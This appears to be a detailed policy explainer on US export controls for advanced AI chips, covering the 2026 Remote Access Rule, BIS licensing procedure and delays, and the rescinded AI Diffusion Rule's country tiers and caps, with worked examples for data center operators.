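A data center that was already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies before the rule came out must have obtained a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, 2026. An operator that applies in January therefore depends on BIS deciding within weeks. A data center that continues without a license will "face future export restrictions," according to the rule text quoted by Morrison Foerster.

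### A contract that crosses the line

Suppose a Japanese operator runs 2,000 H100s at linked sites in Osaka and Tokyo. Its main customer is a national research institute, and it sells spare capacity to anyone who pays. In January 2027 the Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company rents 500 H100s for two years, with an option to add more. The 500 chips total 7,916,000 TPP, so section 744.24 does not apply.

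In September the client asks for 300 more chips. The new total is 800 × 15,832 = 12,665,600 TPP, so the operator now needs a license before it switches them on, even though no one has moved or bought a chip. BIS treats the change from a permitted use to a restricted one as an in-country transfer, and whoever has the chips must get the license, even if that company took no part in importing them.

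The operator has several ways out:

- It can sell the client 257 more H100s instead of 300, which brings the total to 757.
- It can offer newer chips. The client has 4,084,000 TPP left under the line, which is enough for 75 B300s but not for 76.
- It can put the extra chips at a site with no link to the others. The client then has two clusters that cannot work together, and the operator has to keep them apart.
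- It can apply for a license and ask the client to wait.

If a contract gives the client an unconditional right to expand, the operator may have to choose between breaking the contract and breaking US export rules. Katten therefore advises operators to include rights to audit, suspend and terminate in their contracts.

Suppose the operator ignores the problem and supplies all 800, then in December orders 100 B300s for the research institute. Section 744.24 applies to chips going to a data center that serves a covered company above the threshold, and the supplier has to consider the whole data center, not only the customer for the new chips. So the institute's order needs a license because of another tenant. If the operator refuses to discuss its clients because it promised them confidentiality, the supplier has to presume that the data center serves such a company, and the order still needs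 a license. A government that places its national AI computing with a commercial operator therefore has reason to care who the other tenants are. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites assess whether to separate capacity for Chinese customers from the rest.

### The claim that the 2023 rule already covered this

The headquarters rule in section 744.23(a)(3) still applies alongside the new threshold. BIS now says the rule has always covered data centers where a Chinese company uses more than half of the compute.

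The two tests can give opposite answers, because one depends on the amount of computing power a client uses and the other on its share of the chips. The Japanese operator's client had 25 percent of the chips, then 40 percent after expanding, so it never reached half. If the operator had owned only 900 H100s, the client's original 500 would have been 56 percent, and the operator's supplier would have needed a license even though the client was far below 12,000,000 TPP. The same would be true of a site with 100 H100s if a Chinese tenant used 51 of them. The license would probably also be harder to get, because the headquarters rule carries a presumption of denial.

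BIS's reading of the 2023 rule is possible. The rule uses the word "for," and a server maker that fills a building for one Chinese tenant is, in an ordinary sense, shipping chips for that tenant. The 2009 opinion does not settle the point, because it was about whether the cloud provider is exporting something, while the headquarters rule covers the supplier that shipped the hardware.

Hardly anyone seems to have understood the rule this way, and BIS did little to correct them. In January 2026, Crowell & Moring still told clients in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) that BIS did not consider cloud services to be exports. Even BIS, in its May 2026 guidance on the headquarters rule, first described a requirement for exports "to entities" with Chinese parents, used "for" only further down, and did not mention remote users or a 50 percent test. National Law Review describes the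 result as a retroactive ban on a business that had appeared lawful for three years.

Companies that relied on the narrower reading now have to decide whether to report themselves, as BIS advises. Reporting means admitting to a violation that a court might say never happened, while staying silent means losing the credit BIS usually gives for coming forward. US courts are reluctant to uphold penalties when an agency gave no fair warning of what it prohibited. That would help a company fighting a fine, but few companies want to settle the question in court.

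If BIS is right that a server maker needed a license in 2024 and did not have one, General Prohibition 10 could forbid a data center operator to keep using those servers once it knows of the violation, even if the operator never shipped anything. BIS said in May 2026 that legitimate operators could carry on for now, but this assurance concerned only the effect of that guidance, so it is unclear whether it protects a site whose majority tenant is Chinese.

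Nvidia has set the same limit itself. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* summarizes a November 17 CNBC report that the company has indicated it will not sell chips to customers who rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. For a data center that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips, that policy matters more than whether BIS's legal argument would survive in court.

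### Whether BIS can regulate the service

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its authority, does not mention remote access. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has authority for every part of the new rule, and the answer probably differs by part.

BIS's authority is clearest for new shipments, because someone is exporting a physical chip and BIS has long required licenses for particular end uses of goods it controls. It had also already attached customer checks to physical sales. Its January 2026 policy on chips for China, published in the Federal Register (2026), required buyers to screen their own customers and prevent unauthorized remote access.

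Export controls apply less clearly to changes at a data center where the chips are already installed. The 2018 Act defines an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country, and BIS can argue that allocating 800 H100s to a Chinese company fits this definition. An operator could answer that the end use is commercial cloud service both before and after the change, and that it is only selling more of a service BIS had said it did not regulate. Both arguments are reasonable, but BIS has the stronger one when a new client takes over a block of chips, and a weaker case when an existing client only buys more hours.

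The 90-day deadline has the weakest legal support. An operator that keeps serving a Chinese client it has had since 2024 exports nothing and changes nothing about its service. WilmerHale notes that BIS requires a license without identifying the prohibition it would lift. That may explain why BIS doesn't call continued service a violation and instead threatens future export restrictions, which it can impose even if it has no authority over the current service.

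BIS weakened its own position by supporting the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the activities that the 2018 Act lets BIS control. In the House debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Republican Mike Lawler, said that physical export controls do not apply to remote access. Democrat Gabe Amo said more cautiously that the law did not "explicitly" cover it. Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version with Ron Wyden, said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when someone trains a model on advanced chips remotely.

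These statements count against BIS but are not decisive, because what legislators say in 2026 is weak evidence of what a 2018 law means, and sponsors have every reason to describe the gap as wide. They count more heavily against the retroactive claim, because it is hard to see why BIS asked Congress for the power if it already had it and had been using it since 2023.

The 2018 Act exempts BIS's export control decisions from most of the judicial review that federal agencies ordinarily face, so a company's arguments against the rule are most likely to reach a judge when it is defending itself against a penalty.

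The bill would reach further than the rule in some respects. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, when the Secretary of Commerce finds a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. That definition would cover chips in US data centers and could cover items other than chips. The bill would not impose a license requirement by itself, because BIS would still have to write the regulations.

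The House first passed a version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current version on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, and the Senate has not acted on it. Three other bills on chips have moved faster amid the scandal over Nvidia's ties to the Singapore company Megaspeed. Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported on December 4, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that the last lawmaker whose approval they needed had agreed to put them in the annual defense bill.

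BIS may instead get some of the authority from one of those bills, the AI Overwatch Act. The White House added provisions to it on Chinese access through overseas data centers, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). If the provisions stay in the final text, they could settle the argument for future rentals, depending on their wording. The Remote Access Security Act will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors would then have to start again in both chambers.

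## How the US government decides a license

License applications go through the same procedure whichever rule creates the requirement. One example is the Malaysian operator in Johor whose supplier needs a license to deliver 1,000 B200s.

### From filing to decision

The supplier, not the buyer, normally applies for the license. BIS's *Part 750*, which governs license applications, makes the exporter the license holder when the servers ship from the United States. When they ship from elsewhere, such as Taiwan, a US agent may hold the license for the foreign supplier.

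The application describes the chips, the quantity, the intended use and everyone involved in the transaction. BIS considers how reliable each party is and any intelligence on them. It can also ask for a check on the buyer before deciding, and it takes into account whether the buyer or its government prevents the check.

The Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review any application. BIS controls AI chips partly for reasons it calls regional stability, which mainly concern Defense and State. (The regulation also lists the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which closed in 1999.) If the departments disagree, the dispute can go all the way to the president:

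| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BIS checks the application and refers it to the other departments | 9 | 9 |
| The departments recommend approval or denial | 30 | 39 |
| If they disagree, the chair of the Operating Committee decides | 14 | 53 |
| A department appeals to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 5 | 58 |
| The Advisory Committee votes | 11 | 69 |
| A department appeals to the Export Administration Review Board | 5 | 74 |
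| The Review Board votes | 11 | 85 |
| A department appeals to the president | 5 | 90 |

The steps add up to 90 days, the limit within which BIS must resolve an application or refer it to the president. A Senate-confirmed official must sign the first appeal and the head of the department must sign the later ones, so a department has to consider a case important to take it that far.

A license decision can take longer than the 90-day limit because BIS stops the clock while the applicant answers questions or negotiates conditions, during most pre-license checks, and while the State Department seeks assurances from the buyer's government. A department that gives no reasoned recommendation within 30 days is treated as having no objection. But the license is not granted automatically if BIS misses the 90-day limit.

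If BIS intends to deny the application, it must tell the applicant in writing and explain what changes, if any, might lead to approval. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS changes its mind, the denial becomes final 45 days after the letter, and the applicant then has 45 days to appeal.

### Presumptions and case-by-case review

BIS sets a review policy for each type of transaction. Under a presumption of approval, reviewers grant the license unless they find a specific reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant shows that its case is an exception. Under case-by-case review, they presume neither outcome and weigh the factors that BIS has listed. The Johor operator's application gets case-by-case review.

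An application with a presumption of approval can still be denied or delayed. Buyers in the Gulf waited months for chips after their governments reached agreements with Washington.

Outright denials are rare. Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025), a Reuters report, put them at 2 percent of 37,943 applications for all kinds of goods in fiscal year 2023. BIS approved 85 percent that year, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg report from April 2026. It presumably returned the rest, about one in eight, without approving or denying them. The denial rate also excludes companies that never apply because they expect a refusal. When BIS replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips in January 2026, it predicted 100 more applications a year as a result.

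### What a license can require

A license covers only the items, quantity, uses and parties in the application, and it usually lasts four years. If the Johor operator wants 200 more B200s, its supplier has to apply to BIS again. The supplier also needs a new license if someone buys the operator, which gives BIS a chance to review the new owner.

BIS can attach conditions to the license. For AI chips, these can cover site security, regular reports, inspections by US officials, and limits on who may use the computing power. The license holder must pass the conditions on in writing, and BIS may require signed acknowledgments. Other buyers may not be able to look up the conditions. Nazak Nikakhtar, who ran BIS for a time during Trump's first term, told Bloomberg that the conditions for Saudi Arabia and the Emirates were confidential.

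BIS can change, suspend or revoke any license without notice, and it can order a shipment in transit to turn back. A license obtained with a false statement is void from the start. A license's conditions lapse if BIS later drops the license requirement for the items. A data center that accepted inspections to get its chips would then no longer have to allow those inspections under the license, although the chips would remain subject to US export rules.

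### The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) contains the most detailed public list of what BIS may ask for. The rule moved applications to export certain chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Nvidia's H200, with a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, is well within the rule's limits of 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, at 20,919 TPP and about 6,000 gigabytes per second, qualifies so narrowly that BIS probably set the limits to include it, while the B200 far exceeds them.

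Applicants have to certify or document that:

- the United States has enough of the chip, and sales to China will not delay US orders or take foundry capacity from US customers;
- China and Macau will receive no more than half as much of the chip's computing power as US customers have received since its launch;
- no military or blacklisted user will get the chips or remote access to them;
- the buyer screens its own customers, and the applicant has listed any intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places;
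- a buyer that rents out the chips will not pass on the weights of models trained on them (the numbers that make up a trained model) to anyone it has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees;
- the buyer has adequate physical security;
- an independent US laboratory will test samples from every shipment, in the United States, before export.

The condition on model weights means that a chip license can restrict what the buyer does with software it made itself.

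The policy applies only to exports from the United States. Shipments from other countries stay under a presumption of denial (Covington, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, 2026). BIS also kept that presumption for Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China, so in January 2026 a Beijing company had a better chance of getting H200s at its Beijing headquarters than at its Singapore office.

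TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States for testing before exporting them. The government collects a 25 percent tariff when they enter. It introduced the tariff alongside the rule for chips with the same performance limits, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). In December 2025, President Trump had announced that he would allow the sales in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the fee became an import tariff.

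The route through the United States caused trouble in China. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, where officials reportedly feared that chips passing through US territory might carry hidden vulnerabilities. (Ten full orders would be 750,000 chips, which the volume limit would allow only if US customers had received 1.5 million.)

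Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter ending October 25, 2026, about 2 percent of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping them but gave no reason. One analyst told Agence France-Presse that Nvidia seemed to be trying to reassure US regulators, but Beijing's import restrictions alone may explain the decision.

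Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, a Reuters report, adds that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, and that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, because even at $20,000 a chip, that many would be worth $12 billion, five times the quarter's licensed sales. Nvidia may have recorded some of those sales in other quarters, or the estimate may be too high.

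### Letters, opinions and announcements

BIS also decides who gets chips through channels that are quicker and less public than rulemaking. A company that is unsure whether the regulations cover its plans can ask for an advisory opinion, which BIS is supposed to give within 30 days. Later policy changes can weaken these opinions. The cloud industry relied on the 2009 opinion about computing services for 17 years before the Remote Access Rule undercut it.

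In an "is informed" letter, BIS tells a particular company that it needs a license for certain items, buyers or uses, even if the published rules require none. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20, a weaker chip designed to stay within the limits. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 lists the H20 restriction among the bureau's achievements, but its list of that year's regulatory changes has no H20 rule. In July 2025 the government assured Nvidia that it would get licenses, but Reuters's sources said at the start of August that the government had issued none.

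Because BIS does not routinely publish these letters, two suppliers can face different requirements for the same customer, and the customer may not know about either requirement. According to National Law Review, the Remote Access Rule also lets BIS use this power against a data center that it considers an unacceptable risk.

Guidance explains how BIS interprets existing rules. It can come as a surprise, as when BIS said in May 2026 that the headquarters rule had applied to all covered chips all along.

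Officials can also announce that they will not enforce a rule, as BIS did with the AI Diffusion Rule. On October 30, 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly announced a one-year delay of the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. A week later, Bass, Berry & Sims' *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspended For One Year* (2025) warned clients that the rule was still legally in effect because BIS had not yet published the suspension. BIS published it on November 12.

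### How long it takes

BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, a fifth fewer than in fiscal year 2023. Applications took 62 days on average, compared with 60 in 2024 and 38 in fiscal year 2023. BIS calls this expeditious and notes that a 43-day government shutdown slowed its work. A person familiar with its operations told Bloomberg that companies had filed 15 percent fewer applications than in 2024.

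Exporters of advanced technology report much longer waits. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, surveyed 31 of them in early 2026 for its *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. Average reviews took more than 180 days for 56 percent of respondents and more than 300 days for 33 percent. The median was 210 days for companies that sell mainly to China and 135 for the others, though there were only seven of those. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) describes applications pending for one to two years.

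Both surveys reached companies with a reason to complain, and a co-author of the CSIS survey had recently left BIS. But their findings do not contradict the official average, which covers everything from firearms to supercomputers and counts only applications BIS has decided. An application that has waited two years does not raise the average until BIS decides it. Neither the surveys nor the average isolates AI chips for third countries, so the Johor operator has no reliable estimate for an order like its own.

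Staff losses explain some of the delay. BIS had 101 fewer employees in April 2026 than in 2024, a 19 percent drop, and had lost at least 15 licensing officers and the director in charge of semiconductor licenses, according to Transport Topics. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025) reports that Congress's auditors found BIS had lacked a long-term workforce plan since 2016.

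The other explanation is that senior officials insist on seeing individual cases. Bloomberg's sources said that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, could review and block nearly every license, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick often wanted the final word. A person familiar with the bureau denied the account of Lutnick's role and said that tighter control had not caused a backlog. However, WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026) reports that one current and two former employees told NPR in August that Kessler was screening every application for fear of a wrong decision.

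If they are right, the 90-day procedure does little to help applicants. It resolves disputes between departments, but an application that every department supports can still wait for one person to act. In a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, asked whether the Operating Committee and the Advisory Committee were still meeting regularly.

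BIS has requested more new staff for enforcement than for licensing. For fiscal year 2027, it asked for 370 more enforcement posts and for enforcement funding to rise from $122 million to $301 million, along with some engineers to help review licenses, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. Its enforcement staff are stretched too. BIS (2025) told Congress that each officer was handling an average of 26 cases and 19 leads.

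Export control officers at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88 percent of the 1,840 inspections that BIS completed in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025. Only 54 of the inspections took place before a license decision, roughly one for every 560 applications. BIS therefore decides almost every application without an inspection, and a license condition that allows inspections does not guarantee one.

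### Disagreements between departments

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the Remote Access Rule on November 16, 2026, it described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff. Agencies rarely credit others with writing their rules. WilmerHale reads the wording as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule, which seems right, although BIS has not explained the wording.

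The Treasury has no regular role in licensing, but its secretary announced the delay of the Affiliates Rule and its officials helped write the Remote Access Rule. BIS still has to interpret that rule and process the applications. If a data center operator asks whether to add up the computing power of its Chinese clients, BIS may therefore have to answer based on wording it did not choose, and it may not have wanted the rule at all.

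### What a buyer can and cannot predict

The Johor operator can work out from published rules that its supplier needs a license, which review policy applies and which factors BIS will weigh. It can expect questions about its ownership, customers and security. It can't predict the decision date or the exact conditions, and it has no protection if BIS changes the rules after the operator has signed a construction contract.

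Not knowing the decision date causes problems even if BIS approves the license. For an application filed on January 4, 2027, BIS would decide by early April if it met the 90-day limit, in mid-May if it took the median 135 days, and at the end of October if it took 300 days. Nvidia releases a new generation of chips about once a year, so by then the operator might want a different model. The license would not cover that model, so the supplier would have to apply again.

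Kessler tells semiconductor companies that complain of delays to call him to have a license approved, according to Transport Topics. Several companies told CSIS that they had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn the status of their applications. The operator in Johor is not the applicant, so it depends on its supplier's connections as well as its own record.

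## Trust by category: country tiers and approved data centers

In the last months of the Biden administration, BIS twice wrote general tests of trust into the EAR so that reliable buyers would not need a separate license application for every order. In October 2024 it created a standing approval for individual data centers. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted every country into one of three tiers. BIS has since abolished both, but they remain its most detailed public account of what a foreign buyer would have to do to get chips in bulk.

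### The data center program of 2024

A validated end user is a recipient that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has vetted in advance. BIS had used the status since 2007 for certain companies in China, and later in India. In October 2024 it opened the status to data centers in any country where covered chips needed a license, except those in group D:5. At the time, the eligible countries were mainly in the Middle East and Central Asia. Malaysian operators could not use the program because shipments to Malaysia did not need a license.

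Once BIS had approved an operator, any supplier could send it covered chips, and most other controlled goods that a data center needs, without a separate license for each shipment. The rule set no limit on quantity, but BIS could add conditions in the approval letter. Approval covered only particular sites. An operator could move chips between its own approved sites but could not pass them to anyone else in the country.

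In return, the operator had to give BIS:

- a list of current and potential customers, unless the law forbade it;
- an account of its dealings with organizations on US blacklists;
- a description of the physical and digital security at each site, including who could enter and who could log in;
- an information security plan, with an estimate of how much computing power each use would need;
- a plan for keeping prohibited vendors and technology out of its supply chain;
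- an overview of its export control training.

An operator also had to accept on-site reviews by US officials, and its government had to assure Washington that the technology would be used safely. Even if the operator had excellent security, its application depended on whether its government was willing to approach the Commerce and State Departments, and on how those departments responded.

A committee chaired by Commerce, with members from State, Defense and Energy, decided who qualified, according to a BIS release. Approved operators then had to report every six months on their chip inventory, how they used the chips, and what each customer did with them. That is a lot to disclose for a data center that serves its own country's ministries, since the US government would regularly learn which ministry used how much computing power and for what.

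BIS expected only about ten applications. Little more than three months after the program began, the AI Diffusion Rule split it in two.

### Three tiers

The AI Diffusion Rule, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), took effect on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, but companies did not have to comply until May 15. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) describes how the rule required a license to send the most powerful covered chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions depending on the buyer's location.

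| Tier | Who was in it | Access to covered chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top | Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, the United Kingdom | No license for companies based there, and no cap |
| Middle | Every country in neither of the other tiers, including India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates | License required, with a cap on the total for each country |
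| Bottom | Macau and the D:5 countries, including China and Russia | Applications refused |

Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the middle tier at approximately 120 countries, a figure that many news reports used. That is probably too low, because subtracting the United States, the top tier and the D:5 countries from the United Nations' 193 members leaves about 150.

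The AI Diffusion Rule covered the weights of the most powerful closed AI models as well as hardware. BIS required a license to export weights that the developer had not published if training the model had taken more than 10^26 operations. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* explains how BIS used this control to limit cloud services. If a provider let a Chinese customer train such a model on its chips, BIS would presume that the provider had exported the resulting weights without authorization. This let BIS restrict some rentals without claiming that renting out computing power was itself an export.

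### The caps, converted into H100s

BIS set its limits in TPP. Dividing each by the H100's 15,832 gives a number of chips:

| Limit | TPP | Sum | H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small orders, per recipient per year | 26,900,000 | 26,900,000 ÷ 15,832 | 1,699 |
| One middle-tier country, 2025 through 2027 | 790,000,000 | 790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 | 49,898 |
| The same country after a security agreement with Washington | 1,580,000,000 | 1,580,000,000 ÷ 15,832 | 99,797 |
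| One nationally approved company in one country, over two years | About 5.1 billion | 320,000 × 15,832 | About 320,000 |

(For the last row the sum runs the other way, from the White House's figure of 320,000 advanced GPUs.)

The small-order allowance was a license exception open to buyers everywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* also puts the allowance at about 1,700 chips. These orders did not count against a country's cap, so a university ordering 500 H100s would not have competed with a cloud company for a share of it.

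Larger orders needed a license, and BIS would presume approval until the country had used up its 790,000,000 TPP. A government could double that limit by signing an agreement that aligned its export controls and technology security with US policy.

Because the cap was set in TPP, it would allow fewer chips as each chip became more powerful. A country could have used its whole allowance on 49,898 H100s, 21,944 B200s, or 203 racks of GB300s. By the estimate used earlier for four such racks, 203 would draw about 25 megawatts, as much as one medium-sized data center. The cap looked generous to many governments in January 2025, but unless BIS raised it, it would have become tight well before it expired at the end of 2027.

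### Companies approved worldwide or in one country

The AI Diffusion Rule split data center approvals into two kinds, and the difference mattered a great deal to countries that wanted their own computing capacity.

A *universal* validated end user had to be based in the United States or another top-tier country. One authorization would have let it build data centers anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg note. In exchange, BIS required the company to keep at least 75 percent of its computing power in the United States and the top tier, and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. A US company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

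A US cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and another 250,000 either there or in top-tier countries. It could have placed the remaining 250,000 in middle-tier countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one of them, so it would have needed at least four countries to use its full allowance.

A *national* validated end user could be based in any country outside the arms-embargoed group, and its authorization covered only specified locations. It faced a fixed ceiling of about 320,000 H100s per country instead of percentage limits. A national cloud company in Poland or India could have applied for this status, but its headquarters location would have ruled out universal status, however good its security.

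Both kinds of company had to meet more extensive security requirements than the 2024 program's. For cybersecurity, BIS drew on FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest set of controls for unclassified cloud services. Operators also had to protect their buildings, vet staff, reduce their dependence on suppliers in arms-embargoed countries and report regularly on their chips. According to JD Supra (2025), three paragraphs of baseline security obligations would not have applied until January 15, 2026, so an operator approved in mid-2025 could have started receiving chips before it met all the requirements.

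### How a middle-tier country could have bought 100,000 H100s

If Poland had wanted 100,000 H100s by the end of 2027, their combined 1,583,200,000 TPP would have been about twice the country's cap. Poland would still have had several lawful ways to get them.

Licenses under the ordinary cap would have covered 49,898 chips and left Poland 50,102 short. They would also have used up the cap, leaving nothing for other Polish buyers that needed more than a small order.

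An agreement with Washington would have raised the cap to 99,797 chips. Poland would still have been 203 short, but one small order could have made up the difference. The agreement would have required Poland to coordinate its export controls with the United States, and again nothing would have been left for other large buyers.

Small orders alone could have filled the gap under the ordinary cap if 30 separate institutions had each bought the maximum of 1,699 GPUs in the same year, for a total of 50,970. Clusters scattered across 30 sites would have suited universities, but nobody could have trained a leading model on them. Using front companies to combine such orders in a single data center would have been evasion.

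A universal validated end user could have built the whole capacity in Poland without using any of the country's cap. But it could have placed at most 7 percent of its total chips there, so building 100,000 would have required the equivalent of more than 1.4 million H100s worldwide. At the time, only the largest US technology companies could have come near that. Two companies with 715,000 each could have built half the capacity each. In either case, foreign firms would have owned the machines and could later have sold the capacity to someone else.

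The remaining route was through a Polish company with national status. The 100,000 chips were less than a third of that status's ceiling, and they would also have been outside the country cap. This was clearly the best option for a government that wanted sovereign AI compute, because a domestic company would have owned the hardware. The company would still have had to open its sites and records to the US government, and BIS could have withdrawn the approval.

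The country caps were less rigid than much of the commentary suggested. A middle-tier country could get well past 50,000 H100s, but only through companies the US had approved or if its government had signed an agreement with the US.

### Objections and replies

Allied governments objected most to the ranking, which put only ten of the European Union's 27 members in the top tier. The European Commission immediately expressed concern. After the US government dropped the rule, a spokesman told the Associated Press that it would have pushed dozens of countries down to "second-tier status," according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. The rule would also have treated a German company moving a rack of servers from Munich to its Warsaw office as reexporting them to a middle-tier country, even though Germany and Poland are both in the EU's single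 market.

Switzerland pressed Washington for better treatment, and Indian industry groups warned that the cap would hold back data center investment. Both countries had reason to be surprised, since BIS already listed them in group A:5, along with Poland. About twenty of the 37 countries then in A:5 ended up in the middle tier. Mondaq also lists Iceland and Israel among the friendly countries that BIS left out of the top tier.

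BIS said that the top tier held countries with strong protections for technology and close alignment with US security policy, and that other countries could gain more access through agreements. This explains why a top tier existed, but not why it included Spain and excluded Portugal. BIS gave no country-by-country comparison that would have shown Portugal what to change.

Nvidia called the rule misguided and complained that the administration had drafted more than 200 pages in secret. Both Nvidia and AMD argued that limits would push buyers toward Chinese suppliers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that 120 nations had learned from the rule not to count on the United States for AI. Microsoft was an obvious candidate for universal status, but it had its own interest in the rule because the 7 percent limit would have restricted where it could expand.

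The White House said most buyers would hardly notice the commercial burden. Orders below 1,700 chips needed no license, it said, and most of them came from universities, hospitals and research institutes. This addressed the concern for small buyers, but not for a company planning a 5,000-chip cluster in Lisbon. Its supplier would have had to find out who ultimately owned the company, whether the company had any special status, and how much of Portugal's allowance remained, though only BIS could know the remaining allowance.

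BIS invited comments and allowed 120 days before anyone had to comply. But as Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) shows, comments were due on May 15, the day compliance began, so BIS could not have revised the rule in response to them before companies had to follow it.

Some supporters thought the rule was too loose. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, backed it in April 2025 but asked BIS to lower the small-order allowance because smugglers could split large purchases into small ones. Nvidia dismissed Anthropic's account of smuggling as tall tales. Each company's position suited its business, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who want them.

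Later events support the defenders' view of the risk more than their solution. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the rule's aims as limiting adversaries' access to the inputs for advanced AI and keeping most AI data centers in the United States and allied countries. In November 2026 a different administration, worried about the same leakage, issued the Remote Access Rule. That rule did not cap GPU exports to Poland, Switzerland or India, which suggests that BIS could have addressed the risk with a much narrower rule from the start.

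### From non-enforcement to rescission

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce it. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler replacement. President Trump was visiting the Gulf that week, and the countries on his itinerary were among those to which the rule would have capped GPU exports.

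The press release existed in two versions, one with the wording that the department had "announced" a rescission and the other that it had "initiated" one. Senator Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, whether the announcement counted as a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. GAO answered a year after the announcement in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The Commerce Department had argued that the press release only began a process. GAO agreed about the planned rescission but not about the decision to stop enforcement. That decision applied to everyone, took effect immediately and was final, so it was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, and Congress was entitled to review it.

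GAO's finding did not restore the AI Diffusion Rule. Congress could have used it as grounds for a resolution against non-enforcement, but the resolution would have needed either the signature of the president whose officials had decided not to enforce the rule or enough votes to override his veto.

Meanwhile BIS struggled to produce the promised replacement. On February 26, 2026, it sent the White House a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB*, 2026). The official summary described a more streamlined framework for exporting US AI technology securely. BIS withdrew the rule on March 13 (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026) without publishing the text.

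BIS formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in the Remote Access Rule, where it noted that the earlier rule "has never been enforced." It removed the worldwide license requirement, along with the tiers and caps. According to Holland & Knight, BIS also removed the control on model weights and the data center validated end user program. BIS had created that program three months before the AI Diffusion Rule, so removing it went beyond undoing that rule.

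### What survived

According to Morrison Foerster, two parts of the AI Diffusion Rule remain, including the license exception for manufacturing, which covers chips sent abroad for purposes such as development and production. A Malaysian plant that builds servers can still receive covered chips for that work without a license, though a Malaysian data center generally cannot.

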